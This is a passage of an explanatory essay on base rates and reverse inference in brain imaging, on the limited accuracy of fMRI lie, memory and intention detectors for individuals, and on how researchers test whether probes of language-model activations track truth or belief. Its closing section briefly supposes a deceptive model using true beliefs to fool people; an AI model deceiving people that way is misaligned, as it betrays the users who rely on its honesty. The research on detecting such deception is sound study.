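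Poldrack's measure for a brain region is its activation frequency, which was 365/3,222, or 11%, in his BrainMap search. The base rate of language in the same search was 869/3,222, or 27%. Confusing the two can reverse the meaning of a sentence, because the inference from activity to a mental process is stronger when the process is common and weaker when the region is often active. Chang and colleagues (2012) use "base rate" to mean activation frequency when they write of the insula's "remarkably high base rate of activation", which makes it harder to infer a mental state from insula activity.

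### Do people love their phones?

The best-known public mistake in reverse inference involved the insula, a patch of cortex folded deep inside each side of the brain. In October 2011 the New York Times ran an opinion article by Martin Lindstrom, "You Love Your iPhone. Literally". To find out whether phones were addictive, Lindstrom had worked with a neuromarketing firm to scan the brains of eight men and eight women, aged 18 to 25, as they heard or saw an iPhone ringing and vibrating. He noticed a "flurry of activation" in the insula, which he associated with love and compassion, and concluded that the subjects loved their phones rather than being addicted to them.

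Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to the newspaper to object that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies, and that in studies of decision making it is more often associated with negative emotions than with positive ones. Poldrack reproduces the letter in his slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*.

The first objection limits how strongly insula activity can support Lindstrom's claim, just as the number of failed tests limited the evidence from the Department of Energy's polygraph programme. If the insula is active in a third of cases, activity there can at most triple the probability of love, and only if love activates the insula every time. If 5% of the situations people are scanned in involve love, then at least 85% of insula activations come from situations that don't. The slides also give a lower figure, with some points in the insula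 active in as many as 20% of studies, which would raise the maximum probability from three times the base rate to five times.

The same slides quote a 2007 opinion article about American voters that interpreted insula activity in nearly the opposite way. People who disliked the politician John Edwards had more activity there when they saw his picture, and the article took this as evidence of disgust. Nothing in the scans ruled out swapping the two articles' conclusions. One concluded disgust and the other love because of what each writer already believed about politicians and phones.

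### Neurosynth and its equal priors

To improve on informal reverse inference, Poldrack proposed measuring selectivity instead of relying on researchers' memory of the literature. He first tried this by searching BrainMap by hand for one region. In *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* (Poldrack, 2011), the aim was "large-scale decoding", which means doing the calculation for the whole brain and many mental processes at once.

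The best-known tool for this is Neurosynth, a free online platform described in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Calzavarini and Cevolani, 2022). Its software extracts from each published paper the coordinates of the reported activity and the terms used more than once per 1,000 words, such as "pain" or "working memory". For any term and any point in the brain, Neurosynth then estimates the share of papers that report activity at that point, first among papers that use the term and then among papers that don't. These two shares stand in for the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The database now covers more than 14,000 studies.

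To turn this into a probability, Neurosynth by default uses a prior of 0.5 for every term. With prior odds of 1:1, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor, so a displayed probability of 0.80 means only that the factor is 4. The designers chose equal priors to allow a fair comparison between terms that researchers study at very different rates. But the output then needs the same correction for base rates as a probability from a probe trained on equal numbers of lies and honest statements.

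Two terms that Calzavarini and Cevolani mention show how much the prior matters. "Pain" occurs in about 3.5% of the studies and "memory" in about 16%. Suppose a point in the brain has a factor of 4 for both, so that Neurosynth displays 0.80 for each. With the actual frequencies as priors, the probability is about 13% for pain and 43% for memory. A prior of 0.5 also isn't credible for all the terms together, because the database has more than 3,000 and the average study would have to involve over 1,500 of them. Replacing 0.5 with the frequencies in the literature only partly solves the problem, since these reflect what scientists like to study and not how often people are in pain.

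The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline of the brain, responds in many kinds of task. In 2015 the neuroscientists Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that it is selective for pain. They compared pain with executive processing, conflict and salience at eight points in the region, and pain had the highest z-score at all eight. Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected in a blog post that they had compared the wrong numbers. A z-score measures how sure we can be that an association exists, and it grows with the number of studies even when the association is weak. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* gives marketing researchers the same warning about a z-score of 5.39 that Neurosynth returned for "reward".

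If we treat the comparisons in Poldrack's counts for Broca's area as independent, the gap between 19.1% and 8.5% has a z-score of about 8.5, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the Bayes factor is only 2.3.

Yarkoni argued that when a particular study finds activity in the cingulate region, we can conclude "almost nothing" about whether pain was present. That seems right for a single region if we are asking how probable pain is, but some defenders of reverse inference think we should be asking a different question.

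### Comparing hypotheses without priors

As Calzavarini and Cevolani summarise his 2014 proposal, the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that neuroscientists should drop the prior and use only the likelihoods. They would compare how probable the activity is if people are using process X with how probable it is if they are using process Y. One advantage is that they would not need to estimate a prior. Nobody knows the prior probability that a moral dilemma engages fear, and *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* acknowledges that priors arguably lack an objective justification in typical cases. The region also doesn't have to be selective in general, as long as it responds differently to X and Y.

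This works for an experiment that compares two theories, provided that it concludes only that the result supports one more than the other. Take a region that is active in 19% of language tasks, and suppose (the other figures are invented) that it is active in 5% of music tasks and 40% of attention tasks. Activity there favours language over music by almost four to one. A researcher who had considered only those two would report support for language, even though the activity favours attention over language by about two to one. Yarkoni made much the same complaint about the pain study, whose main comparison included only three groups of rival terms.

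Likelihoods alone also aren't enough to determine what to believe about a case. Even if Lindstrom had found that insula activity is three times as probable when people love their phones as when they are indifferent to them, the probability that his subjects loved their phones would still depend on how plausible that was to begin with.

### Knowing the task

Florian Hutzler defends inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. He keeps the prior but proposes calculating every probability for the task that people were actually doing, instead of averaging over all tasks. In his example, as Del Pinal and Nathan retell it, the left fusiform gyrus responds both to faces and to looking up a word in one's mental vocabulary. If the people in the scanner were reading words and saw no faces, the region's response to faces shouldn't count against inferring that they were looking up words.

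A hypothetical example shows how much this can help. Suppose the region is active in 60% of tasks that involve looking up words, 60% of tasks with faces and 5% of all other tasks. Suppose also that half of the tasks without word lookup contain faces. Across all tasks, the false-positive rate (how often the region is active without word lookup) is 32.5%, and the Bayes factor is 1.8. Among reading tasks without faces, the false-positive rate falls to 5% and the Bayes factor rises to 12, which is strong evidence by Jeffreys' convention.

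Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis but objected that researchers rarely use reverse inference this way. They almost always use it in areas where they don't know what to expect, and earlier data from very similar tasks seldom exist. Poldrack thought Hutzler's success in such a narrow setting supported this objection. Another limitation is that if we know a task well enough to have its error rates, we often already know which processes it engages, just as we know that reading involves looking up words.

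Del Pinal and Nathan try to extend the idea to a case where the answer isn't obvious in advance. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say you should flip a switch that diverts it towards one person, but not that you should throw a large person off a footbridge to stop it. One theory is that a moral rule against using people as means overrides concern for saving more lives in the footbridge case, and another is that a negative emotion does. According to Del Pinal and Nathan, Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in regions linked to negative emotion, including the amygdala, when people considered dilemmas like the footbridge, and this favours the emotional theory.

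Critics had pointed out that the amygdala also responds to strong smells, sexual images, trustworthy faces, sharp contours and novelty. Del Pinal and Nathan answer that none of these differs much between the footbridge and switch cases, so comparing the two rules out most of them as explanations. They also reject Hutzler's formula because it takes a single task as given, while this evidence consists of activity in one task and its absence in another. They propose pairing each task with its result and calculating the probability of the emotion given both pairs.

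This move is sound in principle, and good control conditions are designed to allow it, but it works only if the researchers have thought of all the differences that matter. Del Pinal and Nathan's list of things that activate the amygdala includes the sight of living bodies in motion, and shoving someone off a bridge plausibly brings more of that to mind than flipping a switch does. They also discuss another possible difference. People are seldom asked to use a person as a tool, so the footbridge case may be more novel after all. They concede that nobody can calculate the precise probability. Poldrack's list of the regions in Greene's study doesn't include the amygdala, so it is safer to treat this case as an illustration than as a finding.

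The dispute over these experiments continues. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* argues that the regions in Greene's work contribute to many processes, so their activity is a poor test of whether emotion or reasoning is involved. The emotional theory has better support from evidence other than brain scans. Del Pinal and Nathan cite patients with damage to a frontal region involved in emotion, who were unusually willing to approve of pushing the person, and an experiment in which putting people in a good mood had a similar effect. Such evidence raises the prior probability that emotion is involved, as Poldrack had recommended in 2006, so the conclusion depends less on the scan.

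### Networks instead of single regions

Clark Glymour and Catherine Hanson, among others, would infer mental processes from activity in a network of regions rather than a single region. Poldrack suggested in 2006 that this might help, since a process may engage a distinctive combination of regions even if each region takes part in many other processes.

If three regions each had a factor of 2.3 and their responses were independent, their combined factor would be about 12. But regions in a network tend to be active together, and if these three always were, the second and third would add nothing to the first. Neurosynth's classifier, which picks the most likely of several terms for a new activation map, assumes that every point in the brain is independent of the others, as Poldrack notes in his slides. A network, like a region, can also serve several purposes. So the proposal still requires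 measuring how often the whole pattern occurs with the process and without it.

Later decoders have moved towards whole-brain patterns for this reason. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues, 2017) describes its decoder as a step towards interpreting activity across the brain using prior information, so that the context of the experiment can affect the answer. The same logic still applies to a better pattern. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, which discusses the legal and social uses of such methods, warns that an inference from a pattern to anxiety fails if the pattern is also consistent with other mental states.

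### A conclusion or a suggestion?

Calzavarini and Cevolani think people have confused two uses of reverse inference throughout the debate. Both are forms of abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's name for reasoning from a fact to something that would explain it. In the strong form, researchers accept a hypothesis because it explains the activity better than its rivals do. In the weak form, they only decide that the hypothesis is worth testing.

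The pain study is their example of the strong form, and they consider Yarkoni's "almost nothing" too pessimistic about strong reverse inference in general. They think neuroscientists haven't yet settled what makes one explanation better than another. Yarkoni ranks hypotheses by posterior probability and Poldrack used the Bayes factor, and these can disagree. A process with a prior of 0.9 and a Bayes factor of 0.5 has a posterior of 0.82, although the activity is evidence against it. One with a prior of 0.01 and a Bayes factor of 10 has a posterior of only 0.09, although the activity is strong evidence for it. This is a fair point about method, but it gives no reason to believe any particular strong inference, because either measure still requires researchers to supply the likelihoods and think of the right rival hypotheses.

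The weak form survives the objections because it is a modest claim. A search of Neurosynth linked part of the striatum, which researchers mostly associate with reward and movement, to working memory and arithmetic. Earlier studies had missed the connection because they tended to report activity in the cortex instead. Poldrack, too, has called reverse inference a useful way to generate hypotheses, especially when it is based on real data rather than an informal reading of the literature. Researchers now do this routinely. *Comprehensive investigation of predictive processing*, for instance, uses both forward and reverse inference in BrainMap to characterise the regions it identifies.

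Sarah Genon and colleagues used the BrainMap database to profile a small part of the left premotor cortex, which is usually associated with planning movement. They found links to deception, long-term memory and imagining objects or scenes. They suggested that the region performs a more basic function that all these tasks need, such as processing things in sequence. That hypothesis is reasonable to test, but an investigator who took activity in the region as a sign of lying would also suspect people who were honestly trying to remember something.

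## How accurate are brain-based detectors of lies, memories and intentions in one person?

The studies in the reverse-inference debate mostly report group averages. A court or an employer needs a verdict on one person, and often on just one of their answers. That is much harder, because a difference between two group averages can be certain even when the individual results overlap heavily.

Suppose activity in some brain region is, on average, half a standard deviation higher in people who are lying than in people who are telling the truth, and that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The best threshold is halfway between the averages. It classifies a share Φ(d/2) of people correctly, where d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its mean. For d = 0.5, that share is 60%, compared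 with 50% for guessing. The threshold flags 60% of people who are lying and 40% of people who are telling the truth, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

The z-score of the group difference is d√(n/2), where n is the number of people in each group. It is 1.6 with 20 people per group, 3.5 with 100 and 11 with 1,000. The threshold misclassifies 40% of individuals however many people the researchers scan.

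Robinson (2004), in *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, interviewed John Gabrieli, a psychologist who had shown that the brain activity of dyslexic children becomes more normal as their reading improves. But Gabrieli thought that scanning one struggling child would be "among the most useless things to do", and he knew of no purpose for which it would be responsible to interpret one person's scan using group data. Joy Hirsch at Columbia University used single scans to find the language areas that a neurosurgeon had to avoid damaging. She didn't need a group average because she was mapping each patient's own brain.

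### Which object did the thief take?

The psychiatrist Andrew Kozel and colleagues, including Steven Laken, who later scanned Lorne Semrau, ran the best-known tests of fMRI lie detection in individuals. Each participant took either a ring or a watch from a drawer and hid it in a locker. In the scanner, they denied taking either object, so they lied about one and told the truth about the other.

The researchers subtracted brain activity during neutral questions from activity during questions about the ring, and did the same for the watch. They then counted the voxels (small volumes of tissue) that stood out in three chosen brain regions. They took the person to be lying about the object with the higher count. Each count drew on 40 answers, because participants answered each of the 20 questions about an object twice.

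Kozel's group developed this rule in 2005 on 30 people, classifying 93% of them correctly, then tested it on 31 new people and got 28 (90%) right. Kozel, Laken and colleagues (2009), in *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception*, repeated the test in another city with another scanner and got 25 of 29 (86%) right. FORRT's *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists this as the only replication and as a success. The replication wasn't independent, since Kozel led both studies and Laken's company had licensed the patent applications. But the analysis had a good safeguard against bias, because Laken classified the scans without having met the participants or knowing what they had taken. His results matched Kozel's in every case.

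The method achieved its 90% accuracy by choosing between two objects, since everyone in these experiments had lied about exactly one of them. Guessing would have been right half the time. Because every participant lied, the experiments couldn't measure how often the method flags an honest person. If the method is equally accurate for both objects, a "ring" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 28/3, or about 9, for "took the ring" over "took the watch". That is fairly strong evidence if an investigator already knows that the suspect took one of the two, but it isn't evidence that the suspect stole anything.

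The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the 86% result runs from 68% to 96%, which corresponds to likelihood ratios from about 2 to 24.

Kozel's group did include innocent people in another experiment, a mock sabotage. Some participants damaged and stole discs containing incriminating video, others did not, and everyone denied it. Kozel and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 67%, so a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Such a result would raise a 10% probability of guilt to 14%.

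A negative result would be much more useful if the method flagged every guilty person, because anyone it didn't flag would be innocent. But the 100% sensitivity comes from only 25 people, guilty and innocent together, whose lie about the ring or watch the method had also detected. If 12 of them were guilty, a method with a true sensitivity of 78% would still flag all 12 in about one experiment in 20. With that sensitivity and a specificity of 33%, a negative result would reduce the odds of guilt by only a third.

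In the sabotage experiment, accuracy on the ring-or-watch test also fell to 71%. Kozel and colleagues suggest several reasons: they had dropped some questions, participants may have been tired after the first test, and nobody had offered participants money to fool the researchers. These explanations are plausible, but if tiredness or different questions can reduce accuracy this much, the method is not ready for use on police suspects.

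### Lying or merely being selfish

The ring-or-watch test may reach a correct verdict without detecting a lie, because participants had handled one object and not the other, and so presumably remembered it better. *fMRI and Lie Detection* (Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Jonathan Hakun and colleagues in which the item that people were supposed to lie about produced extra brain activity whether or not they were lying about it at the time. The test might therefore identify an innocent person as the thief if they had handled the ring for some other reason.

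Lies and truths in an experiment can also differ in mundane ways. Daniel Langleben's group at the University of Pennsylvania classified single answers as lies or truths with 78% accuracy, and a machine-learning analysis of the same scans reached 88%. But the task required the button press for truthful answers much less often than the other press, so both analyses may have partly detected how people respond to making an unusual movement.

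In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested for such problems using lies that people chose to tell. In each round, each of the 33 participants saw two ways to divide money with another player, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for the other, or the reverse. The other player had to choose one without seeing the amounts. In the deception game, the participant sent a message such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", which could be true or false. In the control game, participants only said which option they preferred, so they could be selfish without lying.

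The researchers averaged each person's scans from the lying rounds into one image and those from the truthful rounds into another. A decoder trained on the other participants told the two images apart for 78.8% of people. On single rounds, its AUROC was only 0.566.

Averaging can account for most of this gap. In the binormal model that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, an AUROC of 0.566 means that the average lie scores about 0.24 standard deviations above the average truth. Each person played 40 rounds, so suppose 20 were lies. If the errors in different rounds are independent, averaging 20 rounds shrinks the random variation by a factor of √20, so the difference between lies and truths grows to about 1.05 standard deviations. Choosing between two such averages would then be right about 77% of the time, close to what Lee and colleagues found. But the researchers could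 average the lies together only because they already knew which rounds were lies, and an interrogator doesn't know that.

A more basic problem is that the decoder trained on deception also separated selfish from generous choices in the control game, where nobody was lying. Its accuracy there was 69.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the 78.8%. When Lee and colleagues used it to distinguish deceptive choices from selfish but honest ones, it did no better than chance.

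They then trained a new decoder to detect deception in the first game while performing at chance in the second. It could distinguish deceptive choices from merely selfish ones. The apparent signal of deception disappeared in the primary visual cortex but remained in parts of the frontal lobe, including the superior anterior cingulate cortex. This is better evidence of a signal related to deception than the ring-or-watch tests provide. But the method removes only what the two games have in common, so the decoder could still be detecting some other difference between making a false claim and stating a preference, such as the effort of working out a plausible message.

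### Seeing a face and recognising it

Memory decoders face the problem that a memory can be wrong. In *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states and past experience*, Jesse Rissman, Henry Greely and Anthony Wagner (2010) scanned people while they judged whether they had seen each of a series of faces before. Participants had studied some of the faces earlier, and the rest were new. A decoder could reliably distinguish the faces that a person experienced as old from those experienced as new, even when trained on other people's scans.

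The decoder did far worse at distinguishing faces a person had seen from faces they hadn't once the researchers held constant the person's own judgment of whether they had seen each face. Wagner and colleagues explain that mistakenly recognising a face produced brain activity similar to that produced by correctly recognising one. In a second experiment, people did a task that didn't ask whether they remembered the faces, and the decoder performed poorly.

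A scan of this kind could help to show that an eyewitness sincerely recognises the defendant. It would add very little evidence that she is right, because the decoder responds in much the same way to true and false recognition, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Witnesses who misidentify someone are often sincere, so the scan would tend to support them too.

### Secret intentions to add or subtract

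In studies of intentions, the experimenter usually fixes the options in advance. In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues (2007) asked eight people to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers they would see a few seconds later. A decoder identified the choice about 70% of the time from activity recorded in the medial prefrontal cortex before the numbers appeared. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) let 14 people press a left or right button whenever they liked. Brain activity from several seconds before people reported having decided predicted which button they would press with about 60% accuracy.

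With two equally likely options, these accuracies correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.3 and 1.5. There is some signal seconds before people think they have decided, but we would also expect 60% accuracy if the early activity reflected a slight leaning that people could still abandon. The decoders were also trained on many earlier examples of the same two choices. An investigator trying to find out whether a suspect is planning a robbery has no scans of the suspect planning and not planning robberies to train a decoder on.

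### Why the figures may not hold outside the laboratory

In most of these studies, researchers told participants to lie. Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, list 45 brain-imaging studies of deception, and at least 26 used instructed lies. Participants chose for themselves whether to deceive in only about ten. Wagner and colleagues report that many researchers doubt whether following an instruction to say something false counts as lying.

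Wagner and colleagues describe a study of real dishonesty by Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton. Participants predicted coin flips for money, supposedly to test whether people can see the future. In some rounds, they kept the prediction private and then reported whether they had been right, so they could cheat. The researchers classified people as dishonest if they claimed to win improbably often. In this group, prefrontal activity rose when people took the opportunity to cheat, and it rose more when they passed it up and admitted a loss. A detector that treated prefrontal activity as a sign of lying would have given some of its highest scores to honest answers.

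The design also shows why realistic tests are hard to run. Researchers can infer from an improbable winning streak that someone is cheating, but they can't tell which of the reported wins were false. Instructed lies avoid this problem because the researcher knows whether each answer is true.

Detectors are also less accurate with uncooperative subjects. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* notes that claims of 90% accuracy or more come from controlled conditions with cooperative and reasonably relaxed people. Some people produce no usable scan. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen cite a review in which researchers discarded 38 of 192 subjects, about 20%, because of head movement or insufficient data. At that rate, a detector with 90% accuracy on the remaining people correctly judges only 72% of everyone scanned.

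People in real cases are also under pressure. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen point out that defendants often hold back anger at an accusation or choose their words carefully, so evidence that someone is suppressing a response isn't necessarily evidence of lying. The questioner's suspicions may also affect the suspect's brain activity, through tone of voice or manner. Research groups use different statistical methods, so two experts could analyse the same scans and reach opposite conclusions.

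Laboratory accuracy also depends on how many lies there are and how researchers present them to the decoder. Lee and colleagues' decoder compared two images from each person, exactly one of which came from lying. In the binormal model, a decoder that is right about 79% of such pairs would be right about only 71% of single images, because it could not compare a person's lie with the same person's truth. A flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If one image in 20 came from lying, about 12% of the flags would be correct.

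Low test-retest reliability is another reason for caution. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Maxwell Elliott and colleagues, 2020) pooled results from experiments that had measured people more than once and found an average reliability of about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation between people is stable and 0 means that none of it is. At that level, a person's unusually high score may well not recur on another day. This is less of a problem for methods that compare two conditions within one scan, since a measure can be poor at ranking people and still respond consistently to a task. But Semrau's scans used such comparisons, and Laken still got different verdicts from them.

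Group results don't always replicate either. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, a review of tests for hidden knowledge, reports that studies with similar procedures did not fully replicate one another's results. Most did find more activity in the prefrontal cortex when people were deceiving or concealing something.

### A retracted study of suicidal thinking

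Small samples can also make a worthless decoder look accurate. In *Machine learning of neural representations of suicide and emotion concepts identifies suicidal youth* (2017), Marcel Just and colleagues scanned 17 young people with suicidal thoughts and 17 without while they thought about words such as "death" and "praise". The researchers reported that a decoder classified 91% of them correctly. It flagged 15 of the 17 people with suicidal thoughts and one of the other 17, which would give a flag a likelihood ratio of 15, ten times the ratio in the mock-sabotage experiment. That would make the result one of the strongest in this field.

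Timothy Verstynen and Konrad Kording argued that the accuracy was inflated. The study used only the words and brain locations that best separated the two groups, and the researchers had picked these using data from the same people on whom they then measured accuracy. Just and colleagues accepted that their method was flawed and retracted the paper in 2023. Suicidal thinking might still leave a trace in a scan, but the retraction removes the evidence that this decoder could detect it, so nobody should use the likelihood ratio of 15.

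If 1,000 decoders guessed at random, each would classify 17 of the 34 people correctly on average, but the best would typically get about 26 right, or 76%. Researchers who report only the best one, and measure its accuracy on the same people they used to choose it, will appear to have found a good decoder. With 340 people instead of 34, the best of the 1,000 would typically reach only about 59%, because accuracy varies less by chance in a larger sample.

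The remedy is to fix every choice before testing the decoder on new people. Kozel and colleagues did this when they tested their ring-or-watch rule on 31 new participants, so their result, though narrower than it sounded, wasn't an artefact of testing the rule on the people they had used to build it.

### Inner speech with a willing user

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal than a scanner. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) worked to help four people with severe speech impairments communicate, using electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, which controls movement. When participants silently imagined saying sentences they had been given, a decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary identified up to 74% of the words correctly.

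A guess from such a vocabulary would almost never be right, so 74% is far more impressive here than in a choice between a ring and a watch. But the participants wanted the decoder to succeed and had helped to build it by imagining known words on request, which gave the researchers correctly labelled examples from each person's brain. Nobody could use the decoder on a stranger, let alone one who was trying to hide something.

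The same study found that the decoder sometimes picked up speech that people did not mean to share. When participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, it detected number words, although nobody had asked them to say the numbers silently. For someone who relies on such a device to speak, this is a false activation, because the device may say a private thought aloud. The researchers tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder for attempted speech to ignore inner speech, and they built another that stayed off until the user imagined an unusual phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

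That 98% is a sensitivity, so it doesn't show how often the device would switch on by mistake.

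## What would show that a probe tracks a model's belief or goal?

In the inner-speech study, the researchers knew which words to look for because they had asked people to imagine them. Researchers can't be sure that a model holds a belief just because they asked it to, and the model's own reports are part of what a belief probe is supposed to check. So even when a probe is highly accurate, they need other evidence that its output matches something the model believes.

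Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use an imaginary uncle who is always wrong about the stock market to explain why an accurate probe may not track a model's beliefs. An investor who knows this about the uncle can make good forecasts by reversing his predictions. The investor's forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe is like the investor because it is trained to give the right label, regardless of how the model uses the information.

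### Did the probe learn the answer by itself?

A powerful enough probe can also memorise the right answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that sort words into 45 grammatical categories, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. For their control task, they gave each word a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because these categories have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's category.

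A linear probe got 97.2% of the real categories right and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's accuracy on the real categories is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the network can memorise random categories almost as well. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real categories.

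*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, since "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and that the best way to do the task is pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity is misleading. Its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe compared, although a different test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe learn random labels, because activations that identify the word make those labels easier to learn.

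A good control has to test for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied probes that predict whether patching in activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes were detecting something besides position.

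A probe that passes such controls may still be detecting something other than the model's belief. True sentences in a test set also tend to be widely believed and to sound like an encyclopaedia, and the activations may contain information about these traits too.

### Early truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that probes could tell true sentences from false ones, even on subjects missing from the probes' training data. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". This is how accurate the probes were on scientific facts:

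| Layer of the model | Plain sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated sentence whenever it was wrong about the original, or roughly 18% of the time. The probes scored above 18% but below 50%. Even after further training that included the plain versions of the same facts and 550 negated sentences about companies, they scored not far above chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in simple sentences but not in general.

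Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It trains the probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0, by minimising

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Burns and colleagues thought that few features of a model other than its knowledge would be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the formula doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, by setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property and doing the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the formula are then zero for every question, so a probe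 for an irrelevant property scores as well as a perfect truth probe.

This proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, the unsupervised probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly. When they instead inserted the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive, though Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only have registered whether the same word appeared twice. In another test, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half the CCS probes predicted her answers and the rest predicted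 the correct ones, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. Levinstein and Herrmann had already found a similar problem with CCS probes on simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and most had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation.

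Later researchers largely fixed the failure on negated sentences. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler reported in *Truth is Universal* that a new classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. The early failures don't show that activations lack a usable signal of truth. But a probe that handles negation correctly could still be detecting what most people believe, because what most people believe about settled facts is nearly always true.

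### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The better a decoded state meets all four, the more reasonable it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy means that the decoded answers are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Beliefs can explain why a model performs well only if most of them are true. The probes that detected "Banana" and "Shed" fail this criterion because they were right about the reviews only half the time. However, beliefs can be false, and a developer could train a model on nothing but lies. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but decided that this would be too hard to test because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe. They apply the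 criterion only to settled questions, much as someone learning an unknown language would start with remarks about whether it is raining.

Coherence means that a sentence and its negation get opposite answers, that paraphrases get the same answer, and that the answer for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" fits the answers for its two halves. The rebuilt truth probes do badly on this test. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) holds that a probe with incoherent outputs has failed to reveal belief. People's beliefs are rarely fully coherent, so a strict version of this standard would rule them out too, and it is better to require a reasonable degree of coherence. A more serious objection is that things other than the model's beliefs can be coherent. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and widely believed and the probability that it is false or not widely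 believed always add up to 1. The beliefs a model attributes to a fictional character could also be perfectly coherent.

Uniformity means that the same decoder works on different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a result by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which different directions in the activations separated true from false for plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could well track truth differently for different subjects. They still require uniformity because a belief is of little use to researchers who have to look for it in a new place each time. A failure of uniformity is therefore a strong reason to distrust the probe on a new subject, though it is only weak evidence that the model has no beliefs.

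Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its output, as people rely on their beliefs. The investor's forecasts fail this test because the uncle never acts on them. But it can be hard to know what a belief should make a model do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help an honest model inform people and a deceptive model fool them, so the same belief can lead to opposite behaviour. Testing for use therefore requires some idea of the model's goals.

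### Changing the activations, or changing the belief

To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers use causal interventions, in which they alter the model's activations and measure the effect on its output. In Marks and Tegmark's version, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, a model has to classify a statement such as "Paris is in France" as true or false. The researchers shift its activations along the direction that supposedly encodes truth, from true toward false, and check whether the model becomes less likely to answer "True".

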